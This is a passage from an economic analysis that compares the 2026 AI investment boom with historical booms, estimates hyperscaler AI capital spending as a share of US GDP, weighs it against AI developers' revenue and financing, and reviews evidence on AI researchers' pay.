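| American railroads, 1870 or the 1880s | About 6% | Railroad spending, definition unclear, in Advisor Perspectives, Tunguz and Aigazine |
| American railroads, average for 1876–86 | A little under 3% | Gross investment in Ulmer, divided by a rough estimate of output |
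| American electrification, 1920s | 4% | Definition unclear and source weak, in Aigazine |
| American telecoms, 2000 | 1.0% to 1.2% | Telecoms investment, in Advisor Perspectives; telecoms and fibre, in Slok |
| American housing, 2005 | 6.6% | The housing boom, in Slok |

Housing is in the table because it involved no new technology. Housing investment was about as large a share of the economy as railway investment was in Britain in 1847, and about five times the telecoms share in 2000. Investment on this scale shows that many people expect to make money, but their reasons may have nothing to do with growth. Slok's figure for the hyperscalers, 1.4% of American GDP in 2025, is well below the housing or railway share.

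### Pay and place

Evidence on specialists' pay is thinner, and much of it concerns famous people. Isambard Kingdom Brunel, the engineer of the Great Western Railway, noted in his diary in December 1835 that the company paid him £2,000 a year. Odlyzko puts British output per head in the 1840s at about £20, so Brunel earned roughly a hundred times as much. A hundred times US output per head today is about $9 million. We can't infer other engineers' pay from his, but very high pay for a few scarce experts is not new. In the internet boom, companies paid many employees partly in share options, most of which became worthless when share prices fell.

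Railways also show that a huge boom need not be concentrated in one district. The number of British stations grew from 353 to 1,480 between 1843 and 1850, and the newly connected districts had fewer people than those already on the network. Investment spread outwards because railways connect places. Electrical manufacturers clustered more, around Schenectady and Pittsburgh, as did internet companies in Silicon Valley. Concentration seems to depend much more on whether a technology's makers need to be near one another than on how much the technology will eventually change the economy.

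### A boom without a transformation, and a transformation without a boom

AI had its own boom in the 1980s in *expert systems*, programs that applied hundreds or thousands of hand-written rules taken from human specialists. One, XCON, configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Japan began a ten-year national project to build computers for such programs, and the American military started a large project of its own. Researchers left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Stanford to found companies nearby. According to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

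The programs worked well in narrow domains, but they failed on cases outside their rules, and the rules were expensive to write and maintain. The market for the specialised computers that ran them collapsed in 1987, when cheaper general-purpose machines caught up. Anyone who relied on the movement of researchers, the clustering of startups or the growth rate of sales would have wrongly concluded that a technological boom was starting. Investment as a share of the economy would not have suggested one, since even $5 billion was only about 0.1% of American GDP in 1988.

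The Industrial Revolution is the only modern change large enough to count as a transformation, so we can check whether that measure was high when it began. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) also makes the comparison, and considers whether AI could bring a second period in which leading countries pull far ahead of the rest. Investment in Britain rose gradually during industrialisation, without an initial burst of spending. Crafts estimated that investment of every kind grew from about 6% of national output in 1760 to nearly 12% in 1831. An early cotton mill cost a few thousand pounds. There was a canal mania in the 1790s, but Odlyzko calls it far smaller than the railway boom of the 1840s, even relative to the size of the economy at the time.

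Someone looking for an investment surge in 1780 would therefore have missed the Industrial Revolution. The absence of a surge is thus weaker evidence against a boom than it appeared in the earlier example, which used invented numbers. This applies only partly to AI. During the early Industrial Revolution, output per head grew by around half a per cent a year or less, and cheap machines could spread slowly from mill to mill. A much faster transformation that ran on chips and power stations would need far more capital in far less time.

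### Hanson's argument from recurring booms

In 2019, the economist Robin Hanson used the history of AI to argue against excitement about it. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, he listed earlier surges of interest in the 1930s, the 1960s and 1970s, and the 1990s. Each time, he said, people pointed mainly to demonstrations of machines doing things they had never done before. The demonstrations were impressive, but people in the 1960s had also assumed that a machine able to play chess could do anything. So to show that the latest boom was different, one would have to show that its demonstrations were a bigger advance over earlier ones than those had been in their day.

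He applied this to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best players of the board game Go. He accepted that it was a jump, but thought it was no larger than others in 70 years of computing. He argued that most innovation consists of many small steps, and experienced researchers agreed that they were not close to human-level AI. He thought it was at least a century away.

Several of these premises look weaker now. Hanson expected most of the value to come from many specialised tools, yet the leading products of 2026 are general systems that each do many kinds of work. Senior researchers no longer agree that human-level AI is far off. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, said in 2023 that he no longer thought it was 30 to 50 years away or more. The present boom also rests on more than demonstrations, since Anthropic alone sells far more than the whole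 expert-systems industry did.

Hanson's main prediction is still open, because nobody has built a system that can do every human job. He still opposed the idea of a sudden takeoff in a 2023 essay, *AI Risk, Again*, written after the release of ChatGPT. Someone could hold that view and still expect human-level AI within decades, so his position on takeoff does not show whether he has changed his predicted date.

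### Frenzy, deployment and bubbles

Carlota Perez, an economist of technology, thinks that booms and busts are a regular part of how new technologies spread. In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), she described five technological revolutions since 1771, each lasting about half a century. In the first half of each, the *installation period*, investors invest heavily in the new industries. This ends in a frenzy in which share prices rise out of proportion to profits and companies build too much. The *deployment period* begins after a crash, and often after governments change the rules. Ordinary businesses then use the infrastructure that the losing investors paid for, and the gains spread through the economy.

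One could treat 2026 as the frenzy of a new revolution in Perez's sequence, with a crash and then decades of useful deployment still to come. But Perez argued in 2024 that AI belongs to the information revolution, which began in 1971 and had its frenzy in the 1990s. On her view, AI would be part of that revolution's deployment, and her sequence gives no reason to expect another crash on the same scale. The theory is hard to test if the same events can fit either before or after a crash. It also leaves little room for transformation, since the Industrial Revolution is the first of five similar waves in it and AI is at most the sixth.

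Perez's deployment period depends on what is left after the crash, and data centres may leave less than railways did. *AI's double bubble trouble*, published by the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences (LIMS), cites an estimate by the analysts Azeem Azhar and Nathan Warren that about a third of AI capital spending goes into short-lived assets such as chips, which stay useful for the most advanced work for about three years. By contrast, a railway embankment from 1847 can still carry trains. The other two-thirds of the spending should last longer, though, and older chips may still do simpler jobs. DeLong (2025), in *Bubbles, Productive & Unproductive; Builders; & Bots*, doubts that any single historical pattern will fit the AI boom. He counts at least twelve dimensions to it and considers only six even somewhat familiar from history.

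Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch's *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019) examines 58 historical cases to explain why some technologies produce bubbles and others do not. It identifies four conditions for a bubble: uncertainty about how the technology will make money, *pure plays* (companies whose fortunes depend almost entirely on the technology) to invest in, novice investors who are able to buy in, and a persuasive story that leads many people to expect the same future. Aeroplanes, transistors and broadcast radio produced bubbles, while lasers, freon and FM radio became big businesses without one.

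Goldfarb and Kirsch combine the conditions into a score from 0 to 8, and in 2025 Goldfarb gave AI an 8. Anthropic's stock-market listing has since strengthened the case by giving the public a large pure-play AI stock to buy. The condition about novices is the most doubtful. In *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, Campbell and Turner examined extensive investor records and found very few people who could count as naive. Railway insiders also invested substantial sums and did no better than other experienced investors. If one of the largest investment booms in history involved so few novices, then a lack of them is little reassurance, and the criteria overstate how much their presence explains. People who score a case after its outcome is known can also easily find the story and uncertainty they expect.

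A high score is also a poor predictor of growth, because aeroplanes and transistors changed the economy far more than most technologies that never had a bubble.

### Which booms get onto the list

The choice of historical cases can determine the conclusion. British railways in the 1830s support the view that patient investors in a great technology do well, but in the 1840s they support the opposite view. Odlyzko complains that economists as eminent as Joseph Schumpeter recorded the early crash of the 1830s boom and missed the profits that came later.

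Failed booms also tend to be forgotten. In the 1820s British investors put about £43 million, slightly over 10% of a year's GDP, into new companies and foreign loans, above all in Latin America. The public later regarded almost all of it as lost. Despite its size, the boom left no railway network behind, and it rarely appears in charts that compare AI with major investment booms of the past.

Ranking booms by their share of GDP introduces a further bias, because it selects only cases with heavy spending. Tunguz's list, which runs from the Second World War down through the railroads to telecoms, excludes transformations that began with little spending, such as the early Industrial Revolution, and failures that stayed small, such as expert systems. It therefore can't show whether heavy spending reliably predicts a transformation.

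The small number of comparable booms makes the problem worse. If we found five, none of which led to a transformation, and each were an independent draw, the true frequency could still be as high as 45% at the usual 95% confidence level. With 58 cases and no transformation, the limit would fall to about 5%. But the cases are not independent, because the investors of 1845 were partly copying those of 1835. Few of the 58 technologies ever promised to automate human work in general, either. The likelihood ratio also requires the probability of a surge before a transformation, and the only transformation in modern history was not preceded by one.

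## Accounts: how large AI capital spending is

To compare AI with the railways, we need AI investment as a share of the economy, but no company publishes a suitable figure. The hyperscalers report their total capex, which is worldwide and includes spending on warehouses and video servers as well as AI. Estimating AI investment as a share of American GDP therefore requires several rough corrections, which together lower the total by about a quarter.

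### What the hyperscalers spend

Charles Fitzgerald, an investor, has added up these companies' capex every year for a decade on his blog, Platformonomics. He includes equipment acquired through finance leases, which accountants treat much like purchases on credit. According to the blog's *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, Amazon spent $134.7 billion in 2025, Microsoft $118 billion, Alphabet $91.5 billion and Meta $72.2 billion. The table's 2023 total comes from *Follow the CAPEX* (Platformonomics, 2026), and its 2026 guidance comes from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The last column assumes American GDP rose from about $28 trillion in 2023 to about $32 trillion in 2026.

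| Year | Capex of the four companies | Growth | Share of US GDP, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $155 billion | | 0.6% |
| 2024 | $251 billion | 62% | 0.9% |
| 2025 | $416 billion | 66% | 1.4% |
| 2026, companies' guidance | $720–740 billion | about 75% | 2.3% |

In the third quarter of 2026, the four companies spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. To meet their guidance, they must spend about as much in the fourth quarter. None has given a total for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks a combined total of $1 trillion is likely. Bank of America's estimate for the hyperscalers goes as high as $1.163 trillion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

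Other published totals differ because companies define capex differently. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft includes finance leases and equipment it has received but not yet paid for, while Alphabet reports only cash payments. A narrower count by Bloomberg, cited in Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026), gives $359 billion for 2025, $57 billion less than Fitzgerald's total for the same companies. Taking one year's figure from one count and the next year's from another can therefore badly misstate the change in spending.

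The growth rate also depends on the starting date. Epoch AI applied a single definition to the four companies and Oracle, and found growth of 72% a year between the second quarter of 2023 and the end of 2025. But 2023 was a low point, because Amazon's cloud business and Meta both cut their capex that year. Voronoi's *Big Tech AI Spending Over Time* gives $162 billion for the same five companies in 2022 and $448 billion in 2025, which is growth of 40% a year, still enough to double spending roughly every two years.

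### From capex to a share of GDP

The midpoint of the guidance for 2026 is $730 billion, or 2.3% of American GDP. Some of this spending would have happened without AI. In 2025 Amazon's cloud business accounted for only 72% of its capex, and the rest went on things like warehouses, trucks and satellites. Google needs servers for search and YouTube, and no company discloses how much of its spending is for AI. Subtracting the whole 2023 total, $155 billion, as a rough estimate of ordinary spending leaves $575 billion. That estimate is too high for 2023, when some of the money already went into AI, but perhaps too low for 2026, because ordinary cloud computing has grown since.

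Some of the data centres are abroad and count towards other countries' investment. At the end of 2025, $66.5 billion of Alphabet's $261.8 billion of long-lived assets were outside the United States, according to its accounts in edgar.tools' *Information about Segments and Geographic Areas* (2026). If all four companies have about a quarter of their new assets abroad, their AI investment in the United States is about $430 billion. This estimate relies on Alphabet's figures alone, and new AI data centres may be more concentrated in the United States than older assets are.

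Leases also complicate the count. Fitzgerald's totals already include finance leases, which made up about a quarter of Microsoft's capex in 2025, so counting only cash purchases understates its spending. In an operating lease, the company records rent as a running cost, and the building's owner records the capex. Meta owns only 20% of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and it will rent the buildings when they open. The other investors' share, roughly $33 billion, is investment that never appears in Meta's capex. Spread over several years of construction, it would change AI capital spending as a share of GDP very little.

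Firms outside the four matter more. The difference between Voronoi's total and Fitzgerald's suggests that Oracle spent about $30 billion in 2025. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, planned to invest $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a summary of Financial Times reporting. Some of that money must pay for rockets and satellites. Adding both companies brings the total to about $550 billion, which still excludes the smaller companies that rent out AI computing and the utilities that build power stations for them. Brookings' *Is there an AI bubble?* (2025) notes that no central database tracks all this investment.

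| Step | AI investment in 2026 | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance of the four companies, midpoint | $730 billion | 2.3% |
| Subtract ordinary spending, at the 2023 level | $575 billion | 1.8% |
| Subtract a quarter for spending abroad | $430 billion | 1.3% |
| Add Oracle and SpaceX | $550 billion | 1.7% |

Goldman Sachs estimates AI capital spending in 2026 at $765 billion, which is a useful check because the estimate is based on chip sales rather than the hyperscalers' accounts. Three-quarters of that is also about 1.8% of American GDP. The corrections are rough, so the agreement is partly luck, and any figure from 1.5% to 2.5% would be defensible.

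AI takes up a much larger share of business investment. Axios put American companies' spending on buildings, machinery and software at an annual rate of $4.3 trillion in early 2026. The corrected $550 billion is about 13% of that.

### What the national accounts record

Statisticians who compile GDP divide spending on a data centre among several categories. The building counts as investment in structures, and the servers, networking gear and cooling machinery count as investment in equipment. Software also counts as investment, including software a company writes for its own use, which statisticians value mainly by its production cost. Land is part of a company's capex but does not count as investment in GDP, because nobody produced it. When an AI developer rents computing from a cloud company, the rent does not count as investment in equipment, because the cloud company's purchase of the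 servers was already counted.

GDP measures production inside a country, so statisticians subtract imports from total spending. Suppose a company buys $10 billion of servers from Taiwan and pays American builders and electricians $2 billion to build a data center for them. Investment rises by $12 billion and imports rise by $10 billion, so GDP rises by $2 billion. The subtraction keeps the imported servers from being counted as American production. It does not mean that they harmed the economy. Chips that an American company designs and a Taiwanese one manufactures are harder to classify, because part of their price pays for American design work.

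Estimates of how much AI investment adds to growth differ mostly because of imports. EconoFact cites estimates of "around 1% of GDP growth in 2025", which presumably means one percentage point, since 1% of a growth rate of about 2% would be negligible. Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, calculated that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American growth in the first half of 2025, although they made up only about 4% of GDP. His categories include products that have little to do with AI, such as office laptops and accounting programs, and he did not subtract imports. Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, did account for imports, and said early in 2026 that AI investment had added almost nothing to growth in 2025.

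With the same corrections, American AI investment by the four companies is roughly estimated to rise from about $195 billion to $430 billion in 2026. The increase is about three-quarters of 1% of GDP, so AI investment adds about three-quarters of a percentage point to growth before subtracting imports. About 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went to servers and networking equipment. If all four companies spend in that proportion and import all of that equipment, the contribution falls to about a quarter of a point. Official growth figures also remove price increases, which this estimate does not, so the true contribution is smaller still if servers became more expensive during the year.

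Investment adds to growth only while it is rising. If AI investment stayed at $550 billion in 2027, it would contribute nothing to that year's growth, and if it fell, it would reduce growth. A transformation would have to come from the productivity people gain by using the data centres.

### How spending compares with revenue

The two largest independent AI developers earn far less than the hyperscalers spend, though the size of the gap depends on which revenue figures one trusts. Anthropic's annual figures are the most reliable because it had to publish audited accounts before selling shares to the public. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) puts its 2025 revenue at $4.59 billion. Financial Express gives $33.24 billion for the first nine months of 2026, including $16.96 billion in the third quarter. Auditors normally review quarterly figures rather than fully audit them,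 but a company is legally liable for what it files.

Over the 12 months to September 2026 Anthropic booked about $35 billion in revenue, while its run rate a month later was $81 billion. Both figures can be correct, because revenue was growing so fast that the latest month was far above the year's average. A run rate matches the coming year's revenue only if sales stay at their latest level. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by more than 140% between the first and second quarters of 2026 and by 47% between the second and third. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, also reported that the company had returned to an operating loss, which Financial Express put at $567 million. Its net loss of $104 billion over nine months was mostly an accounting effect, because notes that investors could convert into Anthropic shares became more valuable as the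 company did.

The evidence for OpenAI is weaker. Its audited accounts for 2025 leaked, and the Financial Times checked them. They showed costs of $34 billion and revenue of $13 billion, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). Figures for the third quarter of 2026 come from press reports of a presentation to investors. *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (PYMNTS, 2026) gives revenue of about $10 billion and an operating loss of $10.9 billion, though the loss figure comes from a single unnamed source.

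Together the two developers took in about $27 billion in the third quarter, when the four hyperscalers spent over $210 billion on capex. This comparison understates the revenue that the spending can bring in, because a data centre earns money for years and the hyperscalers have other AI customers. Google Cloud's revenue doubled over the year to $30.7 billion, according to The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026). Revenue at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, grew by 39% to $46 billion, according to Finance.ua.

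Adding the cloud companies' revenue to the AI developers' revenue would count some money twice. Anthropic's computing costs in the first nine months of 2026 were about $19 billion, more than half of its revenue, and much of that money went to cloud companies. If a law firm pays Anthropic $100 and Anthropic pays $57 of it to Amazon, the two companies report $157 of revenue, but customers outside the industry have paid only $100. Cloud revenue can grow even without outside customers if an AI developer pays its bills with investors' money. *OpenAI财务数据* (杨, 2026) reports from the leaked accounts that OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion in 2025, more than OpenAI's entire revenue.

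### Where the money comes from

Until recently the hyperscalers could easily pay for their data centres out of their existing businesses. In the first nine months of 2025 their operations produced $144 billion more cash than they spent on buildings and equipment. In the same months of 2026 the difference was only $1.3 billion, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), a Turkish news report. Cash from operations had grown by 24% and spending on buildings and equipment by 93%.

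The companies behind that small surplus differ widely. *Free cash flow* is the cash left from a company's operations after capex. In the third quarter it was $18.6 billion at Microsoft, −$33.5 billion at Amazon, −$9.1 billion at Alphabet and −$2.1 billion at Meta. Alphabet reported its first quarter of negative free cash flow in the spring of 2026, after 22 years as a public company.

Companies can cover a shortfall by returning less to shareholders, borrowing, or selling shares, and they have done all three. Alphabet and Meta bought back no shares in the first nine months of 2026, after spending over $66 billion on buybacks in the same period of 2025. LaC News24 reports that the four hyperscalers and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in those nine months. In the third quarter, Alphabet borrowed $28.7 billion and sold $12.4 billion of new shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock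 Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026). SpaceX agreed to a $40 billion deal to lease chips and servers from the investment firm Apollo, and Meta was trying to raise up to $95 billion, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026).

The four hyperscalers lost almost $900 billion of market value after their third-quarter results. Amazon and Alphabet had just said that they would spend more in 2027. Shareholders dislike these plans, so their enthusiasm can't easily explain them. This is some evidence that managers believe in the spending themselves, or fear falling behind, as the British railway companies did.

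Many suppliers also invest in their own customers. Anthropic raised $26 billion from its suppliers AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, according to Playtech's *OpenAI își crește veniturile cu 50%, dar pierde și mai mulți bani* (2026). All seven make chips, sell computing, or both. Amazon agreed to provide up to $15 billion to Anthropic, a major customer for its cloud and chips, according to TheWrap's *Anthropic Reveals $80.7 Billion Loss, $16.3 Billion in Revenue in IPO Filing* (2026).

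Such deals can be sensible, because a supplier that knows its customer well may judge the risk better than a bank, and the deals produce real data centres. But suppose a chipmaker invests $5 billion in a developer, which spends the money on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports $5 billion of sales, although nobody outside the two companies has bought anything. If the developer fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a customer.

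The investments also affect suppliers' reported profits. Amazon's net income of $62.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 included a pre-tax gain of $53.4 billion, mainly on its stake in Anthropic, according to Amazon's *Net sales increased 20% year-over-year* (2026). Amazon's free cash flow was negative over the 12 months to June.

Much of the future spending is already under contract. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of purchase commitments and another $152 billion of obligations, mostly for leases that had not started. OpenAI has told investors that it will spend about $600 billion on infrastructure by 2030. These sums overlap with each other and with Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments, because some of the money Anthropic has promised Google will pay for chips that Google has promised to buy. Like the calls on railway shares in 1846, these commitments could keep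 construction going for some time after confidence falls.

### How long a chip lasts

When a company buys a server, it spreads the cost over the years it expects to use it, rather than subtracting the whole price from the first year's profit. This yearly cost is called *depreciation*. The company estimates the server's lifetime itself, and this estimate has a large effect on profit.

Suppose a company spends $12 billion on chips that bring in $5 billion a year after electricity and other running costs. If it assumes the chips will last six years, depreciation is $2 billion a year and profit is $3 billion. If it assumes three years, depreciation is $4 billion and profit is $1 billion, though the company has spent the same amount of cash. Now suppose it assumes six years but the chips become worthless after three. In each of the first two years it reports a profit of $3 billion, three times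 what it would have reported under the three-year assumption. In the third year it must also write off the remaining $6 billion, which turns its $3 billion profit into a $3 billion loss. Its total profit over the three years is $3 billion under either assumption.

Alphabet depreciates its servers over six years and its data centres over seven to 40. In 2023 it lengthened the assumed life of its servers from four years to six, and its depreciation fell from $13.5 billion to $11.9 billion even though it owned more equipment. By 2025 depreciation was $21.1 billion, according to its accounts on edgar.tools, but capex that year was more than four times as large. Most of the cost of the present boom has therefore not yet been deducted from Alphabet's profits. Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five in 2025 because AI technology was changing faster.

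We can use these lifetimes to estimate what the spending must earn. We assume that 65% of the $575 billion the four companies are spending on AI worldwide in 2026 buys servers, and the rest buys buildings that last 20 years. If the servers last six years, depreciation is about $72 billion a year. An investor who wants a 10% return needs another $58 billion in the first full year. The data centres built in 2026 alone must therefore bring in about $130 billion a year after running costs. If the servers last only three years, the figure is about $190 billion.

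Anthropic and OpenAI together had annualized revenue of about $108 billion in the third quarter, before expenses. Other cloud customers and better-targeted advertising must supply much of the rest of the required revenue, and the requirement will grow with each year of construction. Revenue could catch up within a year or two at Anthropic's recent growth rate, but not if Anthropic's growth keeps slowing as it did in the third quarter.

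### What holds spending back

In October, Microsoft cut its expected 2026 spending from $175 billion to $170 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity. The cut reflected a delay in supply rather than weaker demand, a difference that the spending total alone does not show.

Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (February 2025) called electric power the scarcest resource. It added that even companies with enough money could not build capacity quickly, because components were in short supply and permits and grid connections took a long time. Google's construction took more than a year to speed up after ChatGPT appeared, although Google already had data centres around the world and an experienced purchasing department. The Business Times reports that advanced chips and power were still in short supply in October 2026.

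Memory chips have been scarce since late 2025. AI servers need a fast kind called high-bandwidth memory, and three companies make nearly all of it. When those companies shifted production to high-bandwidth memory, they made less ordinary memory, and prices rose steeply for both. Manufacturers also remember earlier booms that left them with too many factories.

Shortages hold capital spending below what companies would like, because a data centre without power can't use more servers. They also raise the price of what companies do buy. If spending rises by 84% and prices rise by a hypothetical 20%, the quantity of equipment rises by only 53%. So spending may understate how much companies want to build and overstate how much they are building. Continuing shortages suggest that the hyperscalers would have spent more in 2026 if they could, which fits both an ordinary boom and the early stages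 of a transformation.

### Is this more than an ordinary boom would produce?

American AI investment is about 1.7% of GDP. That is above the narrow figures for telecoms in 2000, but well below the peaks of British railways and American housing, and below the average for American railroads over a decade. If the hyperscalers spend a trillion dollars in 2027, their uncorrected share of GDP will reach about 3%, which would make this one of the larger booms on record, but not the largest.

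The growth rate is more unusual than the level. Bloomberg put the four companies' capex a decade ago at $31 billion, which implies that spending grew by roughly 22% a year up to 2023, during the cloud-computing boom that preceded AI. Since then it has grown by about 68% a year, from a much higher base. Such rapid growth has a precedent in British railway investment, which also multiplied several times over between 1844 and 1847.

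This spending could fit an ordinary boom if the AI industry became large enough. Microsoft and Meta each spent about 40% of their revenue on capex in 2025, a record for both. At that ratio, an industry would need revenue of about $1.4 trillion, or 1.3% of world output, to support capex of $575 billion a year. A more mature industry that spent 20% of its revenue on capex would need about $2.9 trillion. Either would be among the largest industries in the world, but economic growth could stay within its historical range.

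The hyperscalers' own explanations for their spending do not depend on a transformation either. Amazon told investors in October that AWS could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028 and reach $1 trillion in annual revenue within five to ten years. The forecast is extremely ambitious, but it describes an ordinary boom. Fitzgerald found no mention of superintelligence in Amazon's or Alphabet's latest remarks to investors. Executives may believe more than they tell shareholders, but they evidently think they can justify the spending without appealing to superintelligence.

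So the spending of 2026 is about as probable in an ordinary boom as before a transformation, and its likelihood ratio is probably not far above 1. That could change if spending keeps growing at 68% a year. The hyperscalers' capex would then be about $2 trillion in 2028 and $3.5 trillion in 2029, when it would exceed 9% of American GDP, a larger share than British railway investment reached at its peak. If capex were 40% of revenue, the industry would have sales of almost $9 trillion a year. Spending on that scale would be hard to explain as an ordinary boom, although it could still end in disappointment.

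## Payroll records and reported offers: what AI researchers earn

The hyperscalers publish their capital spending every quarter but disclose almost nothing about what they pay researchers. Most of the available figures come from press reports about a few famous people. Payroll records are better evidence of what other researchers earn, and they show that pay at the top of the field began to climb in the early 2010s, about a decade before the current surge in capital spending.

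### What the payroll records show

American employers report each worker's quarterly pay to state unemployment insurance offices, and the US Census Bureau combines the reports into a database. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) linked this database to published papers. A paper gives only its author's name and institution, and many people share a name. So they searched for people with a matching name who lived within 50 miles of the institution, then checked who had been on its payroll within two years of the paper. This identified 63% of the listed authors. They counted anyone who published most often in AI or a closely related topic as an AI researcher, which gave 42,000 people between 2001 and 2021.

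The table shows earnings at the 99th percentile, the point where the top 1% begins, in 2015 dollars.

| Group | 2001 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers in industry | $595,000 | $1.94 million |
| AI researchers at universities | $301,000 | $392,000 |
| All publishing scientists in industry | about $840,000 | about $1.3 million |
| All publishing scientists at universities | about $400,000 | about $530,000 |

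The pay gap between industry and universities grew fivefold in AI, from $294,000 to about $1.5 million, but by only 75% for scientists in general. In 2001 the best-paid AI researchers in industry earned less than the best-paid scientists in industry, but twenty years later they earned about 50% more.

Typical pay changed much less. Average pay for men doing AI research in industry rose from $120,000 a year in 2001–10 to $158,000 in 2011–21, and for women it rose from $88,000 to $113,000. At universities, average pay fell slightly after inflation, partly because the field took in more PhD students.

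The number of AI researchers in industry rose from about 7,500 in the first decade to 18,000 in the second. Their pay rose too, so demand must have grown faster than supply, even though immigration helped to meet it. If researchers had only become scarcer, companies would have employed fewer of them. About a third of the additional researchers were born in China or India. Yet American economic growth did not speed up in the 2010s.

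As the gap widened, the share of university AI researchers who left for industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4%. About 70% of those who left stayed in industry for the next five years. After 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, researchers under 40 became 46% more likely to move to large companies at least 20 years old, but no more likely to move to other employers. Akcigit and colleagues think that the transformer favoured companies with plenty of data and computing power. Part of the shift may come from the 20-year cutoff, because Google, founded in 1998, turned 20 at about that time.

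To measure the effect of leaving, they compared researchers who moved from a university to industry with others of the same age and field who moved between universities in the same year. Three years later, those in industry were publishing 64% fewer papers than the comparison group and obtaining more than six times as many patents. They also earned 63% more, while scientists in general gained 23% from the same move. People tend to leave when they get an unusually good offer, so 63% probably overstates the raise industry would give an AI academic chosen at random.

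The records include *vested* shares, meaning those the employee has earned the right to keep, and exercised options. They miss unexercised options and any later gains on shares. They also miss people who never published and researchers abroad, such as those at DeepMind in London. The biggest gap is that they end in 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

### Reported offers since 2025

The 99th percentile of pay in 2021 was roughly $2.7 million a year in 2026 prices. Meta reportedly made offers many times larger in 2025.

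The best-known figure came from Sam Altman, chief executive of Meta's rival OpenAI, who said on a podcast in June 2025 that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Lucas Beyer, who left OpenAI for Meta with two colleagues soon afterwards, denied that they had received such bonuses. Meta's chief technology officer told employees that only a few senior people had received very large offers, and that these were not simply signing bonuses. Almost a year later, Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) still described the $100 million packages as "alleged".

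Other figures came from journalists and usually cover several years. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, had accepted about $250 million over four years. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* relays a Bloomberg report that Ruoming Pang, who oversaw AI models at Apple, received hundreds of millions of dollars over several years. It also reports that Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the startup Thinking Machines Lab, turned down a Meta package that included bonuses worth $1.5 billion. The Wall Street Journal, which broke that story, wrote that the offer could reach this sum over at least six years if Meta's shares did extraordinarily well. Meta called the description inaccurate. Tulloch joined the company a few months later, on terms that neither side has published.

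Meta has to disclose pay only for its most senior executives, so no public document confirms any of these packages. Anthropic's prospectus does document pay at the top of the company. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, received $17.96 million for 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

| Package | Reported amount | Average per year | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's offers to OpenAI staff | $100 million each | One-off bonus, if it existed | Claim by a rival; one recruit denied receiving it |
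| Matt Deitke, Meta | $250 million over four years | $63 million | Press report of an accepted offer |
| Ruoming Pang, Meta | Hundreds of millions over several years | Probably tens of millions | Press report of an accepted offer |
| Andrew Tulloch, Meta | Up to $1.5 billion over at least six years | At most $250 million | Press report of a rejected offer, which Meta disputed |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | $18 million for 2025 | Less, since some of the stock vests over three years | Company filing |

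Very few people received such offers. Jacobs reports in *OpenAI's employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO* that Meta's campaign drew more than 20 people from OpenAI, which had a staff of about 4,000. Epoch AI roughly estimates that most researchers at the leading developers earn about $1 million a year, while a handful of superstars earn over $30 million. The estimate for superstars is only as reliable as the news reports it is based on. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn salaries about twice those at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, according to Epoch AI.

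### Stock pay at OpenAI and Anthropic

Average pay is easier to establish than extreme pay, because companies must account for the stock they give employees. OpenAI told investors in 2025 that its stock compensation averaged about $1.5 million per employee. Jacobs reports that, adjusted for inflation, this was seven times what Google gave in 2003, the year before it listed, and 34 times the average for 18 other large technology companies before they listed. The total for 4,000 people was about $6 billion, or 46% of OpenAI's revenue that year, while companies about to list have typically spent about 6% of revenue. OpenAI expected the total to grow by about $3 billion a year, which would put it near $9 billion in 2026. Cash pay is much lower, even for senior staff. OpenAI advertised a job running its preparations for severe AI risks at $555,000 a year plus equity, according to NDTV Profit's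 *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee*.

Anthropic recorded $1.2 billion of stock compensation in 2025 and $2.2 billion in the first half of 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. Neither figure includes *restricted stock units*, which are shares promised to employees who stay long enough, because these also depended on the company going public. At the end of June, Anthropic still had $26.8 billion of awards to charge against future profits, most of it over about two years. That is about $5 million for each of the 5,300 people it employed in September, or very roughly $2.5 million a year.

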